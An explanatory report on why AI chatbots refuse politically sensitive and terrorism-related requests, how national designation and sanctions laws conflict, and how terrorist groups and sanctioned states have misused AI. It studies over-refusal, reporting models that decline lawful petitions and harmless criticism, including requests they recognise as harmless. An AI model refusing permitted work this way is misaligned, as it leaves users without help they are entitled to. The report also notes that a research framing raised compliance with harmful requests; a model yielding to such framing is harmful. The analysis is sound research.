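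- a stock message that appears in reply to many different questions
- a refusal that the model composes itself.

The researchers assumed that errors and stock messages come from filters, and that refusals the model composes come from its training.

The models refused in 3.3 percent of the 156,486 responses, but rates varied greatly by model and language. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian, which may reflect Russian law or caution about it. Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most in Arabic, while Claude and GPT-4o refused most in Chinese. American designation law explains these differences poorly, because it applies equally whether a user asks in English or Arabic.

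Gemini refused more than any other Western model when Google's default safety filters were on, and it often returned an error message. It refused less with the adjustable filters off. The filters probably account for much of that difference, but the researchers also used two different versions of Gemini, which may account for some of it.

The program that classified the answers marked some sensible replies as refusals. For example, when the researchers asked about Michael Collins, Gemini replied that the name could mean an Irish revolutionary or an American astronaut, and the program counted this as a refusal.

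Technical errors are even harder to interpret. *ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics and repeated every request for 100 fictional users. Of the 37,500 requests, 95 still failed after up to five retries. Sixty-seven of those failures came from one question about the causes of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and from two models made by the French company Mistral. Mistral Medium 3.1 failed on 48 of its 100 requests and Mistral Saba on 19.

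A filter is a reasonable guess at the cause, because a random server fault would be unlikely to affect one topic so consistently. But an empty response doesn't show what caused it, and Banyas and colleagues thought the issue needed more study. US terrorism law is an unlikely cause, because none of the American models returned an error on this question. A third Mistral model didn't either.

The same researchers separately counted 58 responses in which Claude 3.5 declined to provide facts on grounds of discomfort. Most of these went to fictional users who were children, so the user's age seems to have mattered more than any law.

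A model can also answer but leave out sensitive facts. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model left out something that at least 80 percent of the models mentioned, such as an accusation of war crimes. Wenxiaoyan, a Chinese model from Baidu, seldom refused to describe Chinese politicians but often omitted such facts. This finding is tentative because Wenxiaoyan also wrote shorter answers than most models, and the models agreed enough to test for omitted crimes with only nine of the 57 figures born in China.

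### Which lawful requests do models refuse?

Two studies from 2026 give better evidence of over-refusal because the researchers changed one detail of a request at a time. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote imaginary scenarios in which one country commits a war crime or other serious breach of international law against another, then made a second version of each with the aggressor and victim swapped. They asked seven open-weight models to classify the act legally, rate its severity or argue for one side.

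All seven models treated rivals such as Russia and Ukraine less evenly than they treated invented countries or peaceful neighbours such as Sweden and Norway. Their refusal rates also differed widely. The table covers the 600 prompt pairs about rival countries that each model received.

| Model | Developer | Responses that were full refusals | Pairs in which the model fully refused only one version |
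|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Alibaba | 22.2% | 18.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 21.1% | 3.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | MiniMax | 20.3% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba | 10.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Google | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | Mistral | 0.0% | 0.0% |

OpenAI's larger model refused about a fifth of these requests and its smaller model almost none, although OpenAI made both under the same laws. The difference must come from how OpenAI built the models, or from how each one happened to turn out. The requests were also lawful, since a legal analysis of an imaginary bombing doesn't help any real group. But some asked for a defence of the aggressor, which a developer might reasonably want a model to handle with care.

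GPT-OSS-120B also had the best overall score for even-handedness, partly because it tended to refuse both versions of a scenario. A model can therefore score well without helping people who ask about either country.

Unequal treatment can also come from the information in a model's training data. In 22.3 percent of pairs, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise of only one version, for example by responding that the events had never happened. A model trained on accounts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine may treat a Ukrainian invasion of Russia as implausible. The scenarios were set in the future. When Abboud and colleagues moved them to 2023, a year the training data covered, the figure rose to 27.8 percent.

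*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with requests for help with lawful, non-violent politics, such as writing a statement or organising a petition. Each request had three versions, about China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

| Models | Refused when about China | Refused when about a foreign democracy | Refused when about an invented place |
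|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two smaller open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but referred the user to official channels when the city was Chinese. The requests were otherwise identical, so general caution cannot explain the difference. Chinese law imposes political duties on AI services, which may help explain the difference, but Liu and colleagues could not establish whether the law caused it.

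The American models provide better evidence of over-refusal. They refused about 66 of 288 requests concerning China and none of the 288 concerning a foreign democracy. Nearly all of these refusals came when the user wanted to organise other people, not just express an opinion. No US sanctions or terrorism statute forbids an American company from helping an ordinary person plan a peaceful petition in Shanghai. The refusals may instead reflect a humane concern about the danger that organisers face in China.

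The Chinese models also refused 42 percent of requests that only criticised a government, without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the models in Chinese to classify these requests, the three that completed the task correctly distinguished such criticism from mobilisation 95 percent of the time. A model can therefore recognise that a request is harmless and still refuse it, so making models more intelligent will not necessarily reduce these refusals.

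Evasive answers made up 23 percent of the Chinese models' political responses in Chinese, but only 2 percent in English. These answers pointed users to official channels or gave heavily qualified advice without openly refusing. Counting only outright refusals would overstate how helpful the models were in Chinese.

### Is designation law the cause?

These results show that models over-refuse some political requests, but not that designation law contributes to those refusals. A model might refuse to discuss Hamas because its developer's lawyers feared a material support charge. It might also refuse because its training examples linked the name with propaganda, its developer feared bad publicity, or it avoids violent subjects in general.

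These explanations are hard to separate because governments tend to list violent groups. A model that avoids violence and a model that avoids listed groups would both refuse more questions about Hamas than about the Red Cross, so comparing those two organisations would do little to show which explanation is right.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Social media companies removed lawful posts partly because of American terrorist lists, and AI companies face similar incentives. But the AI companies' written bans on terrorism don't mention the lists, and two models from the same company can refuse at very different rates. Designation law may still contribute to refusals about listed groups, but this is unproven.

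### A test that could show it

A researcher could start with pairs of similar groups, only one of which is on the FTO list. Comando Vermelho and Terceiro Comando Puro, for example, are rival gangs in Rio de Janeiro. The United States listed Comando Vermelho in the first half of 2026 but had not added Terceiro Comando Puro by mid-November. The researcher would make the same harmless requests about each gang, such as explaining how it began, describing how it affects schools and translating a news report into English. People who could not see the gang's name would then sort the replies into answers, refusals, evasions and errors.

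A higher refusal rate for Comando Vermelho would not be enough to show that the listing caused the difference, because it is the better-known gang and the models' training data may include more about its crimes. The researcher would therefore need to ask the same questions before and after the listing. In this hypothetical example, the researcher asks a company's chatbot 1,000 questions about each gang at each date.

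| | Refused before the listing | Refused after the listing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comando Vermelho | 4% | 13% | +9 points |
| Terceiro Comando Puro | 3% | 5% | +2 points |

Refusals about the unlisted gang rose by 2 points, which suggests that the chatbot had become slightly more cautious about gangs in general. Subtracting that from the 9-point rise leaves an estimated effect of 7 points, or 70 extra refusals per 1,000 questions. If every reply were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 points either way. It would be larger if the researcher had asked 20 questions 50 times each, because replies to the same question tend to be alike. Results from a single pair of gangs could also be misleading, so the test would need many pairs.

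Training cut-off dates complicate the comparison. A model that finished training in 2025 could not have learned during training about a listing made in 2026. If its answers changed within days of the listing, the likely cause would be a new filter, new system instructions or a web search. A downloaded open-weight model would be a useful check, because its weights stay the same and its refusal rate should not change unless someone changes the software around it.

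If the change appeared only in a new model, it might be due to something else the developer altered. Comparing the results with those for Terceiro Comando Puro would account for this only if the other alterations affected responses about both gangs equally.

News coverage could also explain why a model refuses more questions about a gang after a government lists it as a terrorist group. Many more articles call the gang "terrorist" after the listing, and a model trained on them may learn to avoid the gang as a topic even if nobody at the company thought about the law. The listing would then have caused the refusals through news coverage rather than legal advice. A massacre shortly before the listing, or a listing by another government, could have the same effect.

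Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham offers the opposite test because it lost its FTO status in July 2025 but its SDGT status only in August 2026. If fear of the material support crime caused refusals, they should have fallen after the first date, whereas refusals caused by fear of sanctions should have continued until the second. But the group's leader had already become president of Syria, which could also have led models to discuss it as they would a government. A model trained on text from 2024 might also keep refusing after both dates.

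The three Guatemalan trafficking groups that the United States targeted in November 2026 may provide a cleaner comparison, because only Los Lorenzanas went on the Foreign Terrorist Organization list, while Los Mendoza and Los Huistas came under terrorism sanctions. If refusals rose only for Los Lorenzanas, the material support law would be a more likely cause than sanctions. This would be hard to test because many models probably know little about any of the three groups.

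A cheaper study could use the data that Noels and colleagues published on 2,371 political figures. A researcher could check which of them were on the SDN List and compare how often models refused to describe those who were listed and those who weren't. The researcher would have to compare people from the same country, because otherwise a difference might only show that models refuse more often to discuss Russians.

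The most direct experiment would use an invented militia. Half the prompts would state that the State Department had listed it as a Foreign Terrorist Organization, and the other half would state that the department had considered listing it and decided against it. The prompts would otherwise be identical, and the group could not appear in the model's training data, so any consistent difference in refusals would come from the stated legal status.

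OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing" but permits research, evaluation and benchmarking, so a study that asks only harmless questions should be acceptable under its policy.

A model could react to a listing because its developer chose to be cautious about the law, or because the model learned from text that nearly always describes listed groups as dangerous. Even a clear result would not distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would also need to see the company's instructions to the people who write and grade training examples, or the settings of its filters.

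## What happens when countries disagree about who is a terrorist or an enemy?

Governments mostly agree about al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, but they disagree about Hezbollah, the Taliban and several other groups. The disagreement hardly matters for ordinary factual questions, because American, British and EU law all let a company explain who has listed a group and why. It matters much more when a country punishes people for expressing support, bans a news source or tells developers what their models may say about politics. Some of these laws contradict each other, so a company can't obey all of them by following the strictest one everywhere.

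### Four groups on four lists

In Britain the Home Secretary can ban, or "proscribe", an organisation that she believes is concerned in terrorism, subject to Parliament's approval. The EU keeps its own terrorist list, and all its member governments must agree to add a group. The UN Security Council sanctions people and organisations linked to al-Qaeda and the Islamic State and has a separate programme for the Taliban, but it has no general list of terrorist groups.

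The British, EU and UN columns below give the position at the end of 2025. The American column is more recent.

| Group | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | United Nations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah | Whole group: FTO since 1997, SDGT since 2001 | Whole group banned since March 2019, parts of it since 2001 | Military wing only, since July 2013 | Not listed |
| PKK | FTO since 1997, SDGT since 2001 | Banned since 2001 | Listed since 2002 | Not listed |
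| Taliban | SDGT since 2002; not an FTO as of September 2026 | Not banned, but UN sanctions apply | Not on the terrorist list, but UN sanctions apply | Sanctions on named members and associates, under a programme dating from 1999 |
| Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) | FTO status ended July 2025, SDGT status August 2026 | Banned from 2017 to October 2025 | Under sanctions through the UN list | Listed since 2018 as an alias of the al-Nusra Front |

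Hezbollah is the hardest of the four to describe in one sentence. It has seats in Lebanon's parliament as well as an armed force, and the EU treats only the armed force as terrorist. A model that tells a reader in Paris that the EU considers Hezbollah a terrorist organisation is therefore only partly right. Some EU members go further. Germany, for example, banned all of the group's activities in 2020.

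Governments also end listings at different times. Hall (2026) notes in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* that Britain treated HTS as an alias of al-Qaeda "until recently". Britain lifted its ban ten months before the United States ended its last terrorist listing of HTS. During those ten months, a model could accurately call HTS "US-designated" but not "banned in Britain".

Some of the differences come from principle rather than slowness. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Jonathan Hall (2025), then the independent reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws, explains that Britain had not banned Iran's Revolutionary Guards because they are part of a state, or the Houthis partly because a ban might interrupt aid to Yemen. The United States has put both on the FTO list. Because Britain had not banned the Houthis, British protesters who chanted in praise of Houthi attacks on shipping did not commit the offence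 of supporting a banned group, although they would have if they had chanted for Hamas.

### Where expressing support is a crime

Three offences in Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 matter most for what people write with a chatbot:

- Section 12(1) forbids inviting support for a banned organisation.
- Section 12(1A), which Parliament added in 2019, forbids expressing an opinion that supports a banned organisation while being reckless about whether the audience will be encouraged to support it too.
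- Section 13 forbids displaying or publishing an item in a way that gives reasonable grounds to suspect that the person is a member or supporter.

The maximum sentence is 14 years under section 12 and six months under section 13.

These offences depend on what a person tells an audience, while the American crime of material support depends on who receives help. A student may lawfully give a speech praising the PKK in Chicago. If she gives the same speech in Manchester and doesn't care whether it wins the group new supporters, she could go to prison, even if the PKK doesn't know she exists.

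British law still lets people explain what a banned group wants, report what its leaders say or argue that the government should lift the ban. But an argument against a ban can easily become an argument for the group, and a cautious company may not want its model to judge when that has happened.

### Palestine Action

Palestine Action is a British protest group that mostly targeted defence companies, including the Israeli arms manufacturer Elbit Systems. In June 2025 activists broke into the Brize Norton air base and damaged two military aircraft, and the government proscribed the group in July. The break-in was the last of the incidents that *UK ban on Palestine Action is challenged at top court* (Tobin, 2026) gives as background to the ban.

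Supporters responded by deliberately breaking the law, sitting in public places with placards reading "I oppose genocide, I support Palestine Action", and the police arrested them. Most had done nothing more than display that sentence, which a chatbot could easily write. Those arrested included many pensioners and the Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg. Al-Monitor's *Fight over pro-Palestinian group ban heads to UK's highest court* (2026) reports that Defend Our Juries, which organises the protests, put the number of arrests at around 4,200 by early November 2026. The Supreme Court heard a lower figure of more than 3,000.

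Huda Ammori, who co-founded Palestine Action, challenged the ban in court. In February 2026 three High Court judges found it unlawful. In June five Court of Appeal judges disagreed, calling it a "justified and proportionate" restriction on free expression. In July the Supreme Court agreed to hear a further appeal, but only on whether the Home Secretary had misapplied her own policy. It refused to consider free speech and free association, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Palestine Action founder allowed to appeal proscription in Supreme Court* (2026). If Ammori wins, the ban on Palestine Action may be lifted, but the offences will still apply to every other banned group.

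The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) reports that the justices finished the public hearing on November 5 and reserved judgment. They had apparently not ruled by the start of December, so the ban remained in force. More than 2,000 criminal cases had been put on hold in July pending the result.

The main dispute is about how much of a group's activity has to be terrorism. Ammori's lawyers pointed out that officials had assessed only three of the group's 385 actions over five years as meeting the legal definition. The government replied that serious damage to property can be terrorism even if nobody intends to endanger life. Two Jewish organisations argued that activists had attacked Jewish charities and businesses, but other Jewish organisations said this misrepresented the evidence.

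An AI company has to decide what its model will write, though it doesn't have to take a side in the disagreement. Suppose a user in Leeds asks for a summary of the case, then an article arguing that the ban was a mistake, and then a placard with the slogan. The summary is plainly lawful, and the article should be too. The user could commit an offence by carrying the placard in Leeds, but an American acting on her own could lawfully carry it in New York.

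### Can a chatbot commit these offences?

Hall found in his 2025 report that terrorism offences rarely apply to a private conversation with a chatbot. A chatbot is not a person, so it can't commit a crime, and a user who urges it to support Hamas has not encouraged any human being. If the user keeps the answer to himself, nobody has published anything. Hall calls this a "closed loop" and concludes that terrorism law leaves such a conversation "entirely unrestricted", unless the user is preparing an attack or obtains instructions that would be useful for one.

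The legal position changes once the user shares the answer. If he posts a chatbot's recruitment leaflet for Hamas online, he is as guilty as if he had written it himself. The case is harder when a chatbot replies publicly on a social network, because the user may not be able to predict what it will write. Hall gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that he loves Hamas and wants its flag to show to his online friends. He might break section 13, because his request suggests that he is a supporter.

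Hall's analysis is that these offences pose little risk to companies that make general-purpose models, because training or supplying a model is not the same as inviting support for a group. Another British law punishes people who encourage or assist someone else's crime, but a prosecutor would generally have to prove that the developer intended to do so or believed that it would. Hall compares the developer to someone who sells a word processor knowing that a few of its millions of customers will write terrorist propaganda. He sees more scope to prosecute someone who specially adapts a model for terrorism.

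Hall, whose opinion carries weight but does not bind courts, seems to have become less convinced that new laws are needed. In early 2024 he called for legislation, writing that "only human beings can commit terrorism offences" and that it was hard to find anyone responsible for a chatbot's statements, according to the Irish Examiner's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots*. By 2025 he saw little evidence of a current problem that new laws would solve, though he thought there might be some benefit in acting early. He preferred an offence aimed at programs designed to stir up racial or religious hatred, because it would be very hard to prove that a program was designed to break the narrow terrorism laws.

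Ofcom, which regulates online services, could become a greater concern for AI companies than prosecutors. It enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires services to deal with illegal content, including posts that amount to section 12 offences. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains how the Act applies to chatbots. A chatbot is covered if it works as a service where users can share content, if it works as a search service or if it publishes pornography, according to RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026). Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* adds that a chatbot falls outside the Act only if it does not search multiple websites or databases. Turning on web search could therefore bring a previously exempt model under the Act.

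That gap may soon close. The Crime and Policing Act became law on April 29, 2026, and chatbots are "set to be brought into scope" of the rules on illegal content, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* predicts that ministers will do this through secondary legislation. They will then have to settle whether a supportive answer in a private chat can be illegal content, which is unclear if Hall is right that no crime takes place there. Before they do, a company that feared a fine from Ofcom might stop its model from writing anything sympathetic to a banned group.

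### Can a model quote RT in Europe?

In March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU banned the distribution of RT and Sputnik, two news outlets controlled by the Russian state. It has since banned more than twenty other outlets. The ban applies to television and the internet, and it covers companies that help distribute the outlets' content as well as those that broadcast it. It is part of the EU's sanctions on Russia, so it limits a model's output even when the user is someone in Madrid who isn't under sanctions.

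The European Commission told Google in 2022 that the ban covered search results and social media posts that reproduced RT's material. It also accepted that journalists could report what RT had said, provided this was not a way around the ban. No EU court appears to have decided how the ban applies to chatbots, but the Commission's two positions suggest an answer for most cases.

Under the Commission's reading of the ban, a model that gives a user in Madrid a link to an RT article is probably in breach, because it is doing much the same as a search engine. Translating the whole article is a clearer breach. If the model quotes one sentence to explain what the Russian government claims, and names RT as the source, it is closer to a journalist and the company is probably safe. It is harder to judge a model that repeats a claim it learned from RT in training, when nobody can trace the claim's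 source. EU sanctions law excuses people who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking it. That defence is strong for a claim learned in training but weak for a link with RT's name in it.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, tested how often chatbots use such sources (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). ISD wrote 15 questions about the war in Ukraine, covering NATO, peace talks, military recruitment, refugees and war crimes. Each topic had a neutral question, a biased one and one that ISD called "malicious", which demanded evidence for a fixed view. The researchers put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, which produced 300 answers. They used new accounts and connected through Spain, France, Germany and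 Italy.

| Type of question | Answers citing Russian state-attributed sources |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 11% |
| Biased | 18% |
| Malicious | 24% |
| All | 18% |

ChatGPT cited the most Russian sources and Gemini the fewest. The language of the question made little difference, but the topic mattered more. Grok cited Russian sources in 40 percent of its answers to questions about recruitment. In three languages, ChatGPT also cited an RT article reposted by an Azerbaijani website, so a company that blocks RT's own website could still pass on RT's articles.

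The 18 percent covers answers citing any source that ISD could attribute to the Russian state, including a foreign ministry report. The EU has banned only some of these sources, so the figure is not a rate of illegal answers. ISD also counted citations whether or not the chatbot treated them as reliable. Some "malicious" questions were ones that a real reporter might ask, such as a request for examples of Ukrainian officials forcibly conscripting men off the street. Each percentage for a type of question rests on only about 100 answers, and the four companies have released newer models since. Still, the test shows that well-known chatbots were giving people in EU countries links to banned outlets more than three years after the ban.

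ISD praised Gemini for sometimes declining to help with biased or malicious questions. Such refusals reduce citations of RT, but they may also turn away someone with an honest question about refugees. A company could instead block the banned outlets as search sources and let the model answer from others, which would satisfy the EU while still answering questions on the subject. ISD recommended either blocking Russian state sources or labelling them clearly, but a label would not make it lawful to distribute an outlet the EU has banned. ISD also asked the Commission to explain how the sanctions apply to chatbots.

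### What Russia and China require

Russia uses the word "extremist" for a much wider range of targets than Western governments do. Its Justice Ministry publishes a list of extremist materials with more than 5,000 entries. In March 2022 a Moscow court banned Meta's Facebook and Instagram as extremist. In November 2023 the Supreme Court banned the "international LGBT movement", which has no membership list or headquarters. In April 2025 the same court suspended Russia's ban on the Taliban.

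Russian law punishes the mass distribution of listed materials, and news outlets that mention a banned organisation must state that it is banned. Since September 2025 users can also be fined for deliberately searching for listed materials. Legislators did not write these rules with language models in mind, so it is unclear how a court would treat a model that paraphrases a banned book. A developer selling a chatbot in Russia would have to keep listed texts out of the chatbot's answers and attach the required labels. The developer would also have good reason to avoid the subjects altogether, which may help explain why Russian models refuse political questions so often in Russian.

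China's interim measures on generative AI, of August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and not to produce content that incites subversion, harms national unity or promotes terrorism. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report it to the authorities. These rules go much further than American terrorism law because they apply to a model's output to every user.

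A Chinese technical document from February 2024 also sets targets for how often models refuse. Developers must build one set of at least 500 questions that their model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. Unlike American and British regulators, Chinese officials thus limit over-refusal as well as forbidden answers, at least on paper.

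A Chinese rule can also affect people whom Chinese law does not cover. Liu and colleagues point out that a restriction built into a model's weights comes with every download. A developer in Brazil who builds a product on Qwen may therefore adopt some of Beijing's restrictions without knowing it.

### When Europe forbids obeying US sanctions

The EU's blocking statute, a 1996 regulation, forbids EU companies to comply with certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The EU adopted it because the US was trying to control trade between Europe and third countries. A company can sue to recover losses caused by the US laws listed in the statute, and it can ask the European Commission for permission to comply with those laws if refusing would seriously harm it.

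Suppose a Cuban state company with an office in Madrid wants business accounts from the Irish subsidiary of an American AI company. US sanctions on Cuba apply to foreign companies that Americans own, so the subsidiary must refuse. But it is also an Irish company, so the EU blocking statute forbids it to refuse because of those sanctions. It can lawfully turn the customer away on commercial grounds, and in practice it would probably give no reason.

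In 2018 Telekom Deutschland cancelled its phone and internet contracts with the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under US sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company normally doesn't have to explain why it ends a contract. But if the evidence suggests that the company was complying with US laws that the EU forbids it to obey, the company must prove that it had another reason. The court also told judges to consider whether keeping the contract would cause the company disproportionate harm. Telekom earned about half its revenue in the United States, and any American AI company would have an even stronger claim of harm.

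The statute matters less than its wording suggests. It does not cover US terrorist lists or the sanctions on Russia. The EU also restored many of its own sanctions on Iran in September 2025, which leaves fewer cases where European law favours serving an Iranian customer. Nicolas Guillou, the sanctioned International Criminal Court judge, has urged the EU to use the statute to protect the court, but the EU had not done so by the end of 2025. If it did, the statute might forbid an AI company's Irish subsidiary from closing his account to comply with a US order.

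### One rule, local answers or a neutral answer

The simplest policy for a company is to find the strictest law and follow it everywhere. Meta did something like this when it banned praise of groups on American lists for users worldwide. A chatbot under this policy would refuse to help an American with a speech defending Palestine Action because a British user might commit a crime by giving the same speech. If the company added Russian law, its model would have to treat gay rights groups as extremists. The policy also can't guarantee that the company obeys every country's law. Russian courts have fined Google for blocking Russian channels on YouTube, including some under Western sanctions, and the unpaid penalties have grown larger than the world economy.

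A company can instead give different answers in different countries. Google Maps already does this with Crimea, which users in Russia see as Russian territory and most others see marked off by a dotted line. This approach suits the RT ban, because a company can remove a banned source for users in the EU and leave it available in Brazil. It works less well for facts, because a student in Moscow and a student in Warsaw would get different accounts of the same war without knowing it. Some users would also get the wrong country's answer because of mistaken location checks.

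The third policy is to give everyone the same answer and name the governments behind each label. Asked whether Hezbollah is a terrorist organisation, a model could reply that the United States and Britain list all of it, that the EU lists its military wing, that the UN does not list it, and that it is also a political party with seats in Lebanon's parliament. That answer does not invite support for Hezbollah, so it should be lawful in all the places it mentions. It is also more informative than "yes" or "no", and readers in Beirut and Tel Aviv could both check it.

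This policy depends on current information about the lists, and it works only when a user asks who has listed a group. The company still needs a rule for other requests, such as one for a speech praising Hezbollah. A rule that varies by country would restrict less lawful speech than a global one. In China, even a neutral account of Taiwan's claim to independence could break the rules, so a company has to accept local limits on its chatbot's answers or stay out of the market.

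## What misuse are these limits meant to prevent, and do they prevent it?

Governments want to keep AI away from terrorist groups and hostile states, but both have used it. Boko Haram fighters in Nigeria have used ChatGPT. OpenAI blocks access from North Korea, yet it has had to close accounts whose owners behaved like North Korean agents. In most of the public cases, refusing dangerous help to everyone would probably have done more good than checking users against a government list. Lists are more useful for ordinary tasks such as translation, where the harm depends only on who gets the help.

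### The case for strict limits

If a model translates a terrorist group's leaflets for $20 a month, the group can spend the money it would have paid translators on weapons, even if the leaflets are about a clinic. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of reasoning in *Humanitarian Law Project*.

A company also can't check why someone is asking. For *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorism online, sent 27 models almost 2,500 requests of the kind a terrorist might make. The models complied 17 percent of the time when the user admitted a harmful purpose and 42 percent when the user claimed to be doing research, even though the technical content was the same.

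Capable models can also do the work themselves. In most of the hacking operations that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what it had stolen. A web search can't do that. Sceptics often object that dangerous information is already on the internet, which is a fair point when a model only provides information, such as a paragraph of chemistry, but not when it carries out the operation.

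Hadley (2026), who runs Tech Against Terrorism, also responds to the sceptics in *Guardrails Under Test*, arguing that a long conversation can help a would-be attacker through many small corrections and steady encouragement, even if no single reply is decisive.

### What terrorist groups have done with AI

The best evidence comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who studied Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. The State Department lists both Boko Haram and its Islamic State faction, ISWAP, as foreign terrorist organisations. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich interviewed 27 former members in person, in 57 interviews, and found that both main factions used AI for help with weapons, planning, security and reviewing missions. ADF Magazine reports that they used ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek, and had specialised units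 and internal training for using AI.

Juelich interviewed former fighters, which few researchers manage to do. But they may misremember or exaggerate, and their accounts can't show which attacks would have failed without a chatbot. Sources also disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them mostly to 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, so the study provides little evidence about how well the safeguards on newer models would hold.

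Earlier assessments were less alarming. In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, Wells (2025) found that groups had adopted generative AI fairly slowly, mostly to improve things they already did. He wrote in September 2025, after Juelich's interviewees had left, so the activity she uncovered was already under way when the public evidence still looked thin. Either way, as Broekaert and Clarke point out, a technology does not transform terrorism just because it makes a new tactic possible.

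In November 2025 MEMRI (2025), an American institute that monitors jihadist media, published *Artificial Intelligence and the New Era of Terrorism*, which drew on its own monitoring from 2022 to 2025. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created 'New Era of Terrorism,' Study Reveals* (2025) describes the report as covering both groups' experiments with AI and harms that might come later. This kind of monitoring is good at finding propaganda and the advice supporters give each other, but it rarely reveals what a fighter asks a chatbot in private. Someone who posts about AI may also have no real tie to the group he admires.

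### North Korea and other sanctioned states

North Korea is the best test of a country block, because both US law and OpenAI's own rules exclude it. OpenAI's *Cyber threat actors* (2025) describes accounts the company closed for potential links to North Korean hacking groups. In another case, Korean-speaking users tried to develop malware using methods that security researchers associate with North Korea, but OpenAI could not independently confirm the link.

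Some of the suspected North Korean activity looked much more ordinary. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes people who used ChatGPT to prepare what may have been fraudulent applications for remote IT jobs. North Korea runs such schemes to earn foreign wages. OpenAI could not determine the users' locations or nationalities, and it thought some might be contractors, including some in the United States. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes similar job fraud and a North Korean malware campaign that the company's automated safeguards stopped.

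Anthropic's 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) mentions cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, none of which was on Claude's list of supported countries in April 2026. A case can be tied to a country without the user being there, which is a large part of why blocking by location works badly against spies.

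AI companies can see the conversations, unlike most outside researchers. But they report only on accounts they caught, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic acknowledges that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse". Its larger dataset covers 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but still leaves out everyone its safeguards and investigators missed.

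The reports also can't include people who gave up when they met a country block, so the blocks may work better than they appear to. This unseen benefit is probably small for North Korea, because few of its citizens can get online at all, and those the government sends online to steal are well prepared to get around a block.

### Who used AI in attacks?

Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a tracker of public incidents. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant", involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths, though AI did not necessarily cause those deaths. The totals combine terrorism with violent extremism and "mass violence", and do not show how many users belonged to a designated group. Hadley calls arrests and prosecutions a lagging indicator, because they reflect conduct from months or years earlier.

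*Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from ICCT, a research institute in The Hague, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. The count excludes Nigeria and India, where the links to organised groups are clearest. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at New Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025.

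Several of the best-known Western cases involve no group. In *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, Varga (2026) discusses attacks including those in Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Tumbler Ridge, Canada. He argues that counterterrorism officials are looking for extremists who use AI deliberately, and that their usual tools miss cases where no such person directs the process.

| User's affiliation | Examples | Could a terrorist list have identified the user? |
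|---|---|---|
| Member of a group on the FTO list | Boko Haram and ISWAP fighters | Only if the company could connect the account to the group |
| Cell aligned with a listed group | Red Fort explosion, 2025 | Perhaps, but alignment is not membership |
| Extremist motive, no known membership | Palm Springs clinic bombing, 2025; alleged school plot in Montreal, 2026 | No |
| No established terrorist cause | Las Vegas car explosion, 2025; Tumbler Ridge school shooting, 2026 | No |

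These examples aren't a representative sample, so they can't show what share of attackers belong to listed groups. Hadley gives the most emphasis to those who radicalise alone, and complains that people in the debate often confuse them with organisations that direct their members to use AI.

### Which limit could have mattered?

To keep out Boko Haram and the Delhi cell, a country block would have had to cover Nigeria and India, which together have about 1.7 billion people, and it still would not have kept out a bomber in California.

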